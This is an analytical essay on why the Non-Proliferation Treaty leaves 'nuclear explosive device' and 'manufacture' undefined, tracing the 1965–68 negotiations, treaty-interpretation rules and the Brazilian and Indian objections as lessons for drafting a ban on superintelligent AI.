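# The undefined terms "nuclear explosive device" and "manufacture" in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and what they show about wording an AI ban

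## What the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids and which words it leaves undefined

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments first signed it on 1 July 1968, and it entered into force in 1970. It has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China are nuclear-weapon states, and Article VI requires them to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other parties are non-nuclear-weapon states, which have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection of their civilian nuclear industries.

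That promise depends on two terms that the treaty does not define. The forbidden object is a nuclear weapon or "other nuclear explosive device", and the most disputed of the forbidden acts is to "manufacture" one. A state that buys a finished bomb has plainly broken the treaty, but it is much harder to say when a state that designs a bomb, or makes parts for one, has begun to manufacture it. The negotiators knowingly left both terms undefined. Drafters of a treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, will have to decide whether to do the same.

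### The undertakings in Articles I and II

UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text that the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes, has a preamble and eleven articles, none of them a list of definitions. In Article II each non-nuclear-weapon state undertakes:

- not to receive nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices from anyone, or control over them, directly or indirectly;
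- not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them; and
- not to "seek or receive any assistance in the manufacture" of them.

The ban on receiving concerns finished devices. Spies (2007), in *Iran and The Limits of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, takes "control" to mean the independent ability to use a weapon. On that reading, an ally may have American or Soviet weapons on its soil as long as it cannot fire them alone, an arrangement common in both Cold War alliances when the negotiators wrote the treaty. Spies concedes that one can argue the opposite. A state breaks the ban on seeking assistance by asking for help, even if nobody gives any. But the ban covers only help with "manufacture", so its scope depends on the same undefined word.

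Article I sets out the matching duties of the nuclear-weapon states. They may not transfer weapons, devices or control over them to "any recipient whatsoever". Firmage (1969), in *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, points out that these words cover even an international organisation. The nuclear-weapon states also may not "assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to manufacture or acquire a device.

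Articles I and II are not symmetrical, although some commentators have called Article II a mirror reflection of Article I. Shaker (1980), who sat in the Egyptian delegation at the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (ENDC) in Geneva, where the treaty was negotiated, considered that description an oversimplification in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. Article I does not stop the five nuclear-weapon states from manufacturing weapons for themselves. Article II contains no promise to refrain from helping others, so a non-nuclear-weapon party could assist a state outside the treaty. Shaker called this a "serious loop-hole" (quoted in Spies). Article III does, however, require safeguards on the nuclear material and equipment that a party exports.

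### The one term with a definition

Articles I and II work only if everyone can tell the two classes of state apart, and the treaty does define the difference. Under Article IX(3), a nuclear-weapon state is one that "has manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967.

The drafters tried several wordings. The first American draft, of August 1965, referred to "independent power to use nuclear weapons", and the American amendments of March 1966 referred to "controlling" them. The Soviet draft of September 1965 used "possessing". Shaker recounts that the British delegate objected to that word because it had no date attached, so a state could put off ratifying until it had built a bomb, and because it also covered a state that merely held another state's weapons in custody. India's delegate objected that the label "non-nuclear" was inaccurate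 for a country with a large civilian nuclear programme that had chosen not to build weapons. The Americans then adopted "non-nuclear-weapon state". In a 1967 Hudson Institute paper, D. G. Brennan argued that the best criterion would be the national decision to fabricate or otherwise possess a nuclear explosive, rather than a nuclear test.

The negotiators preferred to use a nuclear test as the criterion. Their definition of a nuclear-weapon state consists largely of the words that Article II leaves undefined, but it works because an explosion before 1967 determines which states qualify. Five states were known to have exploded devices by then, so nobody had to ask when any of them had begun to manufacture. Shaker found one hypothetical gap, which is that a state that had secretly exploded a device before 1967 could reveal it later and claim the status, but no state has done so.

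The definition also permanently prevents any other state from qualifying as a nuclear-weapon state. India, which was not a party to the treaty, exploded a device on 18 May 1974. Shaker reasons that if India had then wished to join, it could have done so only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, because the treaty has no third category. It would have had to give up making such devices or persuade the parties to amend the treaty.

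### From ore to weapon

A non-nuclear-weapon state can violate the treaty by manufacturing a nuclear explosive device, even if it never explodes one. Manufacture comes near the end of a long industrial process, and most of that process has ordinary civilian uses.

A nuclear weapons programme starts with uranium ore, which a state mines and concentrates. It then needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction of a nuclear explosion. The state can enrich uranium, which raises the share of uranium-235, or it can produce plutonium by using uranium as reactor fuel. A reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium from the used fuel. The next stage is weaponization, which means designing, testing and building the explosive device. Finally, the military needs a missile or an aircraft to deliver the device.

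| Stage | Civilian use | Position under the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and concentrating uranium | Raw material for reactor fuel | Lawful for peaceful purposes |
| Enriching uranium | Fuel for reactors | Lawful for peaceful purposes, under safeguards |
| Running reactors and separating plutonium | Electricity, research, new fuel | Lawful for peaceful purposes, under safeguards |
| Weaponization | Peaceful nuclear explosions, such as digging a canal | Article II forbids "manufacture", without a stated starting point |
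| Delivery | Aircraft and rockets have many | Outside the treaty |

The overlap in the middle rows worried governments from the start. In a July 1968 message to the Senate, which Firmage quotes, President Lyndon Johnson warned that by 1985 the world's peaceful power stations would probably produce enough by-product plutonium for tens of bombs every day. Firmage also quotes Secretary of State Dean Rusk's testimony that the treaty covers "bombs and warheads" but not delivery vehicles. The preamble supports this reading, since it mentions nuclear weapons "and the means of their delivery" separately.

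Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, "in conformity with Articles I and II". The right therefore does not extend to manufacturing nuclear explosive devices, but the treaty does not define "manufacture". Non-nuclear-weapon states may not make these devices even for civil engineering, such as digging canals, so Article V promises them the benefits of any peaceful nuclear explosions at a price that excludes research and development costs.

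Article III obliges every non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement (Arms Control Association), the state declares its nuclear material and activities. The IAEA then assesses whether the declaration is correct and complete, mainly by accounting for the material and keeping it under surveillance. Completeness is harder to verify. The agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq in 1991, and in 1995, according to the US Department of Energy (2021), its Board reaffirmed that the agreements should serve to verify both correctness and completeness. On 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA (2025), and 144 of them also had an additional protocol, which gives inspectors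 more information and wider access.

Safeguards do not fully match Article II's prohibition, however. Inspectors track nuclear material, while Article II forbids making a device, much of which contains no nuclear material. Spies cites an American diplomat, Jackie Sanders, who told the parties in 2005 that in an extreme case a state might build a complete mock-up of a bomb's non-nuclear shell while meeting all its safeguards obligations. Spies also reports what he describes as the prevailing view, that a state cannot build a complete bomb without violating Article III at some point, because a bomb needs fissile material. That argument is persuasive for the finished weapon, but much less useful for the design work and parts that may come years earlier. Whether Article II forbids those depends on what "manufacture" means.

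### How an undefined treaty word gets its meaning

The NPT appoints no court or committee to settle what its words mean, so governments and lawyers use the general rules for reading treaties in Articles 31 and 32 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The Convention does not itself govern the NPT, because Article 4 limits it to treaties that states conclude after it has entered into force for them, and it entered into force only in January 1980, after the NPT had opened for signature. But Article 4 also preserves any rule that binds states independently of the Convention. The rules of interpretation do so as customary international law, which is general practice that states accept as law.

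The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' principal court, confirmed this again on 21 May 2026. In *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), an advisory opinion on a 1948 labour treaty, it applied Articles 31 and 32 as custom. The opinion is a convenient guide to the method because the problem was so similar. The labour treaty gives trade unions the right to organise their "activities" but does not define the word, and the Court had to decide whether it covers strikes.

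The Court began with the ordinary meaning of "activities", which generally covers any action in pursuit of an objective and so can include a strike. It read the word in context, alongside the neighbouring articles, and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose, which is to protect freedom of association. It also reasoned that a treaty's failure to mention something excludes it only where the text, context and purpose point to exclusion.

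The same steps narrow the meaning of "manufacture" but don't fix where it starts. In ordinary English the word can mean a process of production or the completed making of a product. Article IX(3) lists manufacturing and exploding separately, so a state can manufacture a device without testing it. Article II's ban on "assistance in the manufacture" fits a process better than a single moment. But Article IV protects peaceful enrichment and reactor work, so the process can hardly begin at the uranium mine. The treaty's purpose favours a wide reading, since a ban that applied only to the finished bomb would usually come too late to prevent anything. The Russian, French, Spanish and Chinese words also count, because Article XI makes all five texts equally authentic.

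Article 31 also gives weight to later agreements between the parties on how to read the treaty, and to later practice that shows they share a reading. The threshold for practice is high. In the labour case, a significant majority of the parties had accepted that the treaty protected strikes, but the International Court of Justice held that opposition from a number of states ruled out an agreement of the parties through practice. The court still counted the majority's conduct, but only as supplementary evidence.

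The natural place for the parties to agree on how to read the NPT's undefined terms is the review conference they hold every five years. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without a consensus document, and the United Nations blamed divisions over a paragraph on Iran for defeating the last efforts. Amending the treaty would be harder still, because Article VIII requires the approval of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Even then, the amendment would bind only the states that ratified it, so a new definition of "manufacture" could apply to only some parties.

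The remaining source is the drafting history, which Article 32 of the Vienna Convention treats as a supplementary means of interpretation (Villiger, 2009, *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*). An interpreter may use it to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, or to determine the meaning where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure or leads to an absurd result. "Manufacture" may well be ambiguous, so the Geneva negotiations matter more here than they would for a clearer word. They may not settle its meaning, though. In the labour case, the International Court of Justice examined the drafting record and found it inconclusive. The court held that the treaty in that case protected the right to strike, but expressly left the content and limits of that right undecided.

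Article 31(4) of the Convention also gives a word a "special meaning" if the parties so intended. A government that relies on this rule has to establish that the parties shared the intention. One negotiator's account, such as the one the United States gave of "manufacture" in 1968, is not enough to prove this.

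## Why the negotiators defined neither "nuclear weapon" nor "manufacture"

In September 1965 the Soviet Union proposed forbidding states even to "prepare for the manufacture" of nuclear weapons, but it later dropped that wording. In March 1966 the American delegation listed "nuclear weapons" among the terms to define but left the definition blank. The main accounts of the negotiations do not fully explain either choice. Several explanations are possible, but an explanation that works for one term often fails for the other.

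### How the two superpowers drafted the treaty

Both delegations inherited the word "manufacture" from the UN General Assembly's Irish Resolution of 4 December 1961, which called for a treaty under which states without nuclear weapons would promise not to make them. NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT* (2018), a collection of documents from the period, begins with that resolution. Every later draft kept the ban on manufacture.

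The United States presented its first draft to the ENDC on 17 August 1965, and the Soviet Union answered with its own on 24 September. The two governments disagreed mainly about West Germany. The United States was still considering a multilateral nuclear force, a NATO fleet whose nuclear weapons several allies would own jointly. Timerbaev, a member of the Soviet delegation, writes in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) that the Soviet negotiators mainly wanted to prevent that force and to deny West Germany access to nuclear weapons. The hardest bargaining over Articles I and II therefore concerned "transfer" and "control", and "manufacture" received much less attention.

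The two sides settled those articles in the autumn of 1966. William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and the Soviet delegate Alexei Roshchin led a small working group that met confidentially, usually in Foster's room at the Waldorf-Astoria hotel in New York. The group met from late September until almost Christmas. By early December it had a text of Articles I and II that, according to Timerbaev, went into the final treaty unchanged. The two governments presented identical drafts of the treaty on 24 August 1967.

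### The blank entry for "nuclear weapons"

Before any of this was settled, United Nations records show, the United States submitted amendments to its own draft at the committee's 250th meeting, on 22 March 1966. Article IV(d) of the amended text left a blank after the words "nuclear weapons". Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, told the committee that the United States was convinced that a definition was needed but did not think it essential at that stage. He said experts could write one "at an appropriate technical level at the appropriate time".

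Timerbaev reports that the United States and the Soviet Union decided, in later consultations, to leave definitions of "nuclear weapon" and "manufacture" out of the text. His account is good evidence that the two governments made this choice jointly. He gives no reason for it, although he took part in the talks and wrote about them at length three decades later.

Foster did tell the committee, on 8 June 1967, that all nuclear weapons share the ability to release a huge amount of energy in a short time from a source of small volume and light weight. Nobody objected, and Timerbaev concludes that this description became part of the negotiating history. That conclusion is probably too strong. Shaker found that delegates to the General Assembly were still confused about the meaning of "nuclear weapons" in the spring of 1968, weeks before the treaty opened for signature. He thinks only American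 officials' testimony to Congress made the meaning clear. Delegates who did not object to Foster's description may have seen no reason to argue about it.

At hearings before the Senate Armed Services Committee on 27 and 28 February 1969, a senator asked Gerard Smith, the new director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, why the treaty did not define "nuclear weapons" or "other nuclear explosive devices" (U.S. Congress, *Military implications of treaty on non-proliferation of nuclear weapons*, 1969). In Shaker's account, Smith mostly explained what the terms meant rather than why the drafters had not defined them. The only official American explanation that Shaker quotes is therefore Fisher's promise of a later technical definition, which implies that the definition had been postponed.

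### The Soviet ban on preparation

The Soviet draft of September 1965 went further than the treaty does. It would have forbidden states "not possessing nuclear weapons" to manufacture them or to "prepare for the manufacture", whether alone or with others, on their own territory or abroad. Shaker thinks the drafters had West Germany in mind. In 1954, as part of the arrangements for joining NATO, West Germany had promised not to manufacture atomic weapons on its territory, which left open what it might do elsewhere or in partnership with an ally.

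Alva Myrdal, who represented Sweden on the committee, questioned the word "prepare" on 24 February 1966. She agreed that it was important to block the road to nuclear weapons as early as possible. But she said that manufacture was a long ladder with many rungs, and that the committee had to decide on which of them it was "reasonable and feasible to introduce the international blocking".

The decisions she placed at the bottom of the ladder were to plan research on nuclear weapons, to study alternative programmes and to acquire fissile material. A state might even build an enrichment or reprocessing plant before its leaders had made any political decision to have a bomb. The decisions she regarded as operative, such as organising tests, were higher up. These would give clear and convincing evidence of a weapons programme, which the earlier decisions could hardly do.

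A ban on the last step alone would, in her words, "come late in these long chains of decisions". A ban on the first steps would require someone to examine "the preliminary thinking of politicians and the laboratory research of scientists". She thought this would be difficult and that governments would see it as undesirable interference. She asked whether the committee could find "a middle link" and focus the prohibition there.

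Myrdal was asking for more precision, so her speech is not a defence of vague wording. Her difficulty was that the steps towards a weapon where a ban would prevent the most are also those where the evidence of intent is weakest. The middle steps have the same problem, because they involve enrichment and reprocessing plants that a peaceful programme may also use. She did not say which step she would choose.

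Sweden's defence research institute concluded in 1955 that the country could build a nuclear weapon if it had plutonium, according to Physics Today's *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, and the institute's scientists designed a programme with a goal of 100 tactical weapons. Timerbaev notes, when he reports the Swedish objection, that this work had continued into the early 1960s. Sweden therefore had an obvious interest in a treaty that did not condemn preparation. That is a reason to be careful about its motives, but it does not weaken Myrdal's argument, which would apply equally to a state that had never considered a bomb.

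Four weeks later the Americans took up part of the Soviet wording. Their amendments of March 1966 mentioned preparation, but only in the ban on assistance. As Shaker reads the text, a non-nuclear-weapon state could have prepared to manufacture weapons if it had no outside help. Timerbaev describes the amendments as a response to Myrdal and as a ban on preparation, without mentioning that limit. Shaker's account is more specific and probably more reliable on this point. The Americans may have limited the ban to assistance because help from abroad is easier to detect. It involves a second state and often a shipment, while work at home may leave nothing for outsiders to see.

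The final treaty does not mention preparation. Shaker infers that a non-nuclear-weapon state may seek and receive assistance with activities that do not themselves amount to manufacture. A lawyer could go further and argue that the treaty permits all preparation because the drafters rejected the wider wording. That is the best argument in the drafting history for a narrow reading of "manufacture", but it depends on why the drafters dropped the reference to preparation. They may have meant to allow preparation, or they may have thought that "manufacture" already covered the preparation that mattered most. The United States said in 1968 that some work short of a finished bomb would count as manufacture, which fits the second explanation better.

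### Technical difficulty, secrecy and haste

Technical difficulty is a documented reason for leaving "manufacture" undefined. The United States said in 1968 that it could not formulate a comprehensive definition. Myrdal's ladder shows why one would be hard to write, since any list of forbidden steps would either omit some route to a bomb or include work that peaceful programmes also do.

The same reason is unconvincing for "nuclear weapon". The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 already defined an atomic weapon by the device's principal purpose. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which set up a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Latin America, contained another definition, and the ENDC had the text among its documents from 21 February 1967, six months before the two superpowers presented their identical drafts. The Latin American definition had a flaw that soon caused a dispute over peaceful explosions, but negotiators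 who wanted a definition could have corrected it. Fisher himself had described defining the term as a task that experts could complete.

The negotiators may have left "manufacture" undefined for reasons of secrecy, because a definition that listed every stage of weapons design might have instructed the governments it was meant to restrain. This is only an inference. Fisher did not mention secrecy in the statement that Shaker quotes, and neither does Timerbaev when he describes the joint decision to omit the definitions. Secrecy also cannot explain why "nuclear weapon" was left undefined, because Congress had published its definition of an atomic weapon in 1954, and a functional description of that kind reveals no secrets.

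Time pressure is much better documented. Before the talks of autumn 1966, the Soviet foreign ministry warned the Communist Party's Central Committee that ten countries could soon begin producing nuclear weapons. The list included India, Israel, Sweden, Japan and West Germany, which the Soviets considered the most dangerous. Foreign minister Andrei Gromyko's instructions for New York said that a treaty would become immeasurably harder to reach if the two powers did not act soon. Timerbaev recalls that the delegations negotiated almost entirely in English because it was faster.

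Still, haste explains why the Americans left a blank in March 1966 better than it explains why they never filled it. The negotiators had time to write definitions, since they worked for another eighteen months after agreeing on Articles I and II. They spent about a year of that on Article III, largely because Western European governments wanted their own regional agency, Euratom, to inspect them instead of the IAEA.

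A related explanation seems more plausible. The United States had to negotiate at length with its NATO allies before they would accept the December 1966 text. Any new definition would have changed the scope of both articles and given every ally a reason to reopen them. This too is an inference, since neither Shaker nor Timerbaev cites a document that gives this reason, but it fits with the wording of the two articles not changing again.

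### Protection of civilian industry

Non-nuclear-weapon states said openly that they feared for their civilian industries. On 17 November 1967 the Swiss government sent the two co-chairmen a memorandum interpreting "manufacture or otherwise acquire". It said the words did not cover uranium mining, enrichment, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel, or the production of fuel elements and heavy water, so long as the purpose was civil. The Swiss added that the co-chairmen could confirm this. Timerbaev says that neither power objected. In May 1968 Japan asked that fusion reactors and several kinds of reactor research also stay outside the prohibition.

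The Soviet wording of 1965 would have made all of these activities suspect, since a hostile neighbour could call them preparation. The wish to protect industry is therefore a strong explanation for why the two superpowers dropped "prepare". The documents establish that at least the non-nuclear-weapon states had this concern, but it is only an inference, though a reasonable one, that the superpowers dropped the word because of it.

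Another change in the Soviet position may have contributed. The Soviet draft of 1965 had no article on safeguards. By November 1966 the Soviet Union was proposing that every non-nuclear-weapon state accept IAEA inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities, and its chief concern was West German reactors. With inspectors inside those plants, it would have less need for a rule against preparation. The Soviet Union thus moved from a broad prohibition without verification to a narrower one backed by inspection. Neither Shaker nor Timerbaev describes this as a trade, but the sequence suggests that inspection made the broader prohibition easier to give up.

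Protecting industry is a much less persuasive reason for leaving "manufacture" undefined. An express exemption for civilian enrichment would have protected Swiss and Japanese companies better than the lack of a definition did. Switzerland wrote its memorandum because the treaty text contained no such assurance.

### NATO's nuclear arrangements

Mason Willrich, a former assistant general counsel of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, offered a political explanation in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1968. He suggested that a definition like the one in the Treaty of Tlatelolco would have highlighted a Soviet concession over the existing American arrangements in NATO. Shaker was inclined to agree, though he wrote only that such a definition would "perhaps" have had this effect.

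The explanation involves delivery vehicles. The Latin American definition excludes the means of transporting or propelling a nuclear device if they are separable from it. The same words in the NPT would have stated openly that a missile or an aircraft is not a nuclear weapon. They would have made it plain that the United States could keep supplying such systems to its allies, including West Germany, while keeping control of the warheads. The Soviet Union, which had spent years denouncing West German participation in nuclear affairs, would have had to sign a treaty containing that definition.

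Soviet conduct in 1966 and 1967 is consistent with Willrich's suggestion. Timerbaev confirms the concession itself, writing that Gromyko's ministry had decided before he left for New York that nuclear consultations within NATO should not block the treaty. On 28 April 1967 the Americans formally gave the Soviet delegation their interpretations of Articles I and II, under which the treaty did not cover delivery vehicles or the stationing of American weapons on allied soil. Roshchin replied on 27 May that the Soviet Union would not be bound by a unilateral interpretation. He addressed one point, whether a future European federation could inherit British or French weapons, and did not specifically object to the others. Secretary of State Rusk repeated the interpretations to the Senate in July 1968, and Moscow again did not react. William Alberque, who introduced the documents for NATO, writes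 that the two powers cooperated closely on a text that would accommodate the alliance's arrangements.

The negotiators also used general wording elsewhere in the same articles to spare the other side embarrassment. The Soviet delegation wanted Article I to forbid transfers to military alliances or groups of states by name. The Americans, who by then had given up the multilateral force in practice, refused to say so in the text. The two sides agreed to ban transfers to "any recipient whatsoever". Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, observed that a text of this kind ruled out the force without publicly snubbing the Germans. The general wording disguised an American concession, and Willrich's theory is that the missing definition also disguised a Soviet one.

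The theory has two weaknesses. First, the Americans left the definition blank in March 1966, about six months before the Soviet Union softened its position, so they can't have done it to hide a Soviet concession. At most, the theory explains why nobody filled it in afterwards. Second, Timerbaev is frank about the Soviet compromise on NATO but does not connect it with the missing definition. Willrich's suggestion is worth taking seriously because he had worked for the agency that negotiated the treaty, but it remains an informed inference.

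American missiles in West Germany raised questions about what counts as a weapon and who controls it, but not about when a state begins to build one, so they don't explain why the negotiators left "manufacture" undefined. The documented reasons are the difficulty of drafting a definition and the fear that it would cover civilian industry.

In spring 1967, Roshchin refused to be bound by the American interpretations of the treaty. Foster's delegation answered on 2 June that no government could impose its reading on the others, and that it was not asking the Soviet Union to agree. By the same argument, the United States could not impose on other governments the view of "manufacture" that it published the following year.

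## "Nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device": what counts as the forbidden object

Article II forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to manufacture nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, and governments have disagreed much less about what these objects are than about what counts as manufacturing them. Most accept that "nuclear weapons" are bombs and warheads, and that "other nuclear explosive devices" are explosives of the same kind meant for peaceful work. The treaty doesn't include these explanations, which come largely from the United States. It had to reassure its allies that the treaty would not affect their existing arrangements, and later to tell Brazil and India that the treaty would forbid them to make nuclear explosives for peaceful use, as they hoped to do.

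### Bombs and warheads, but not missiles

The usual reading of "nuclear weapons" goes back to a short American document. West German diplomats wanted to be sure the treaty was compatible with NATO's nuclear arrangements, and on 18 January 1967 they discussed twelve questions with American officials. Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear…*, follows the answers through several rounds of discussion in NATO's council and reprints the final text, known as the Questions and Answers, which contains the interpretations that the Soviet delegation received on 28 April.

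According to the first answer, the treaty "deals only with what is prohibited, not with what is permitted". It prohibits the transfer of nuclear weapons, "meaning bombs and warheads", but does not deal with delivery vehicles, so an ally could receive a missile without its warhead. Allies could also plan together for nuclear defence and host American weapons, because neither transferred a weapon. If the allies decided to go to war, the treaty "would no longer be controlling". A new federated European state could also inherit the nuclear status of one of its members.

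American officials did not expect the Soviet Union to endorse any of this. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified records, William Foster told the West German ambassador in January 1967 that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit. But his colleagues wanted to avoid flaunting weapons aimed at the Soviet bloc. An American briefing paper from that March, *Questions Most Likely to be Asked* (1967), said that the Soviets understood the American interpretations but could not be expected to accept NATO's arrangements publicly.

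According to Shaker, Adrian Fisher later told the Senate that the Soviets and key members of the ENDC had seen the Questions and Answers before publication and had not objected. Their silence is weaker than agreement, since the Americans had foreseen it and knew the reason for it. This matters little for missiles and aircraft, where the preamble supports the American reading, but it matters more for the answers about control, which have much less support in the text.

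The definition applies to both offensive and defensive weapons. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed to the Senate that it covers atomic demolition munitions, which are nuclear charges that soldiers place by hand. It also covers the nuclear warheads of missile defence systems. Edward Teller, a physicist who opposed the treaty, complained that this would deprive American allies of missile defences of their own and drive more of them out of NATO.

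### Submarines and other military uses of nuclear material

A nuclear-powered submarine is not a nuclear weapon in the treaty's sense. When Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, explained this to a congressional committee in 1966, he called the submarine a weapons system but said it would use nuclear power solely for propulsion. The same reasoning excludes armour-piercing shells made of depleted uranium, which are weapons and contain nuclear material but do not release nuclear energy in an explosion.

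These objects fall outside Article II, but Article IV does not necessarily protect them, because it covers only nuclear energy "for peaceful purposes". *What's Intent Got to Do with It?* (Jonas and Braunstein, 2018) gives submarine fuel and depleted uranium as examples of materials that are neither nuclear explosives nor strictly peaceful. The treaty does not define "peaceful purpose" either. The United States has long taken it to mean "non-aggressive" rather than "non-military", which would leave room for a submarine reactor. Jonas and Braunstein disagree, and conclude that American policy should not treat either material as a peaceful use.

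If they are right, the treaty neither forbids a non-nuclear-weapon state from building a nuclear-powered submarine nor guarantees its right to do so. Other states could then refuse to supply the reactor or the fuel without infringing any right under Article IV. By writing a narrow prohibition and a separate guarantee of peaceful use, governments thus left a gap in which a state can lawfully run a military programme.

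### Why the treaty covers peaceful explosives

The words "other nuclear explosive devices" first appeared in the identical American and Soviet drafts of 24 August 1967. Shaker traces them to the 1963 Test Ban Treaty, which forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. An American draft of August 1962 would have allowed peaceful explosions but subjected them to controls, because they were difficult to tell from weapon tests. The Soviet Union refused the controls, so the final text prohibited both kinds of explosion.

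Fisher raised the subject in the non-proliferation talks on 9 August 1966. The American case had four steps:

1. The technology of a peaceful nuclear explosive is the same as that of a nuclear weapon.
2. A state that develops the peaceful explosive therefore also gains the ability to make a weapon, and could use or easily adapt the device itself as one.
3. A treaty that banned only weapons would let a state acquire them under a civilian name.
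4. The treaty must therefore ban both.

Few delegations disputed the first step. A group of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General confirmed it, and Malaysia's delegate told the General Assembly that he found it hard to know "where to draw the line" when the technology did not differ. The second step combines a weaker claim about capability with a stronger one about the device itself. In the record of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, Fisher stressed that developing nuclear explosives for any purpose would inevitably give a state the capability to make nuclear weapons. But an enrichment plant also brings a state closer to a weapon, and the treaty protects peaceful enrichment. The U.S. Department of State's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967), which embassies delivered to foreign governments with the August draft, added the claim about the device.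 It described the two technologies as "essentially indistinguishable" and warned that peaceful devices "could easily be adapted for use as weapons". An enrichment plant cannot serve as a bomb, so this claim justifies banning peaceful explosives without also banning civilian industry.

Fisher also argued that if a country without nuclear weapons began a programme of peaceful explosions, other governments could hardly believe that its purpose was only peaceful. The United States had studied such explosions for years and still had difficult technical problems to solve. A country without nuclear weapons would find the work far harder, because the most attractive projects, such as canals and dams, needed the most sophisticated devices. It would have to spend so much on scientists, materials and plant that no economic benefit could justify the programme. This argument depends on high costs, whereas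 the argument from technology would hold even if peaceful explosions became cheap.

To compensate for the ban, the nuclear-weapon states offered to carry out peaceful explosions for others. In Shaker's view, the drafters could have written only "nuclear explosive devices", which obviously includes nuclear weapons, and they kept "nuclear weapon" because the term was in common use. If so, the supposedly residual phrase, "nuclear explosive device", sets the limit of the prohibition. Proving a violation would never require showing that a device was meant as a weapon.

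### The objections of Brazil and India

Brazil and India led the few states that rejected this extension. On 18 May 1967 Brazil's delegate told the ENDC that his country did not intend to acquire nuclear weapons, but would not give up the right to do research without limitation and eventually to manufacture or receive nuclear explosives for "great engineering work". Brazil had in mind projects such as digging canals, connecting river basins and recovering oil and gas.

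Brazil's delegation also disputed the American claim that a peaceful device is nearly a weapon already. It argued that a state able to carry out peaceful explosions would still have to take several further steps before it could manufacture weapons. This objection has limited force, because the state would already have the explosive, and the further steps would turn it into a practical weapon for an army. Brazil also pointed out that a state can make nuclear weapons without first carrying out a nuclear explosion, so a ban on explosions could not completely prevent states from making them. That is true, but Article II bans making the device, whether or not anybody explodes it.

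Brazil's delegation also argued on grounds of fairness, saying that making peaceful countries give up nuclear explosives was roughly like making them give up conventional explosives for industry. India's delegate made a similar point on 8 June. He said that Switzerland, a highly developed country, does not manufacture cars but would still not want to sign away the right to make them, in case it one day became economically desirable. He added that India would much rather import peaceful nuclear devices, but that this had to be its own decision.

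India's argument had some force as a point about who should decide, though not as a claim that a nuclear explosive is as harmless as a car. The treaty let five states go on developing these explosives and made all others depend on those five, and both Brazil and India feared that the technological gap would widen. But the case for banning peaceful explosives depended on neighbours' fear of them, and the comparison did not address that fear, because Switzerland's neighbours would have no reason to fear a Swiss car factory.

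Both sides could also appeal to the General Assembly's 1965 resolution, which had asked for a treaty without loopholes that might let states spread nuclear weapons. Brazil and India noted that the resolution mentioned only weapons. Most governments replied that a treaty allowing peaceful explosives would contain such a loophole. When Brazil submitted amendments to protect its position in October 1967, India was the only other member of the ENDC to sympathise with them. Brazil defended the same right under the Treaty of Tlatelolco, reading its Article 18 as permitting peaceful explosions.

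India had a further reason, which its delegate did not mention in the speech about cars. According to American records in the National Security Archive collection, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, facing China and Pakistan, saw no alternative to keeping open the option of producing nuclear weapons. This supports the American suspicion that a peaceful programme might serve more than one purpose, though it does not refute the economic argument.

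### A possible harmless explosive

Japan and Italy accepted the ban on peaceful nuclear explosive devices but did not regard it as necessarily permanent. On 10 May 1968 Japan's delegate told the General Assembly that advances in knowledge might one day make it possible to distinguish peaceful devices from weapons, and that it would then be "only logical" to regard the restrictions on peaceful devices as no longer applicable. Italy took the same position and repeated it in a note when it signed the treaty on 28 January 1969.

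The reservation follows from the American argument that peaceful explosives must be banned because they are indistinguishable from weapons. If that is the only reason, the ban should end once the two can be told apart. But Article II contains no such condition. It forbids "other nuclear explosive devices" without mentioning whether they could serve as weapons, so it would cover even a device that could only dig canals. Shaker therefore thinks the parties would have to amend the treaty to allow such a device, although he doubts that anyone could ever invent one. His reading fits the text better. A reservation in one government's note cannot repeal part of a treaty for everybody else, and under the Japanese and Italian approach each state could decide for itself when the technology had changed enough.

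### India's explosion of 1974

In 1972 India's defence minister, Jagjivan Ram, told Parliament that scientists at the country's Atomic Energy Commission were studying underground nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device that it described as peaceful. The explosion did not violate the NPT, which did not bind India, and the Test Ban Treaty did not prohibit underground explosions.

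The peaceful label would have made no difference under Article II, but it was useful outside the treaty. Shaker quotes an earlier prediction by the American writer Bader that domestic nuclear explosions could bring India much of the prestige China had won with its weapons, at far lower cost and without the "onus of becoming a nuclear weapons country".

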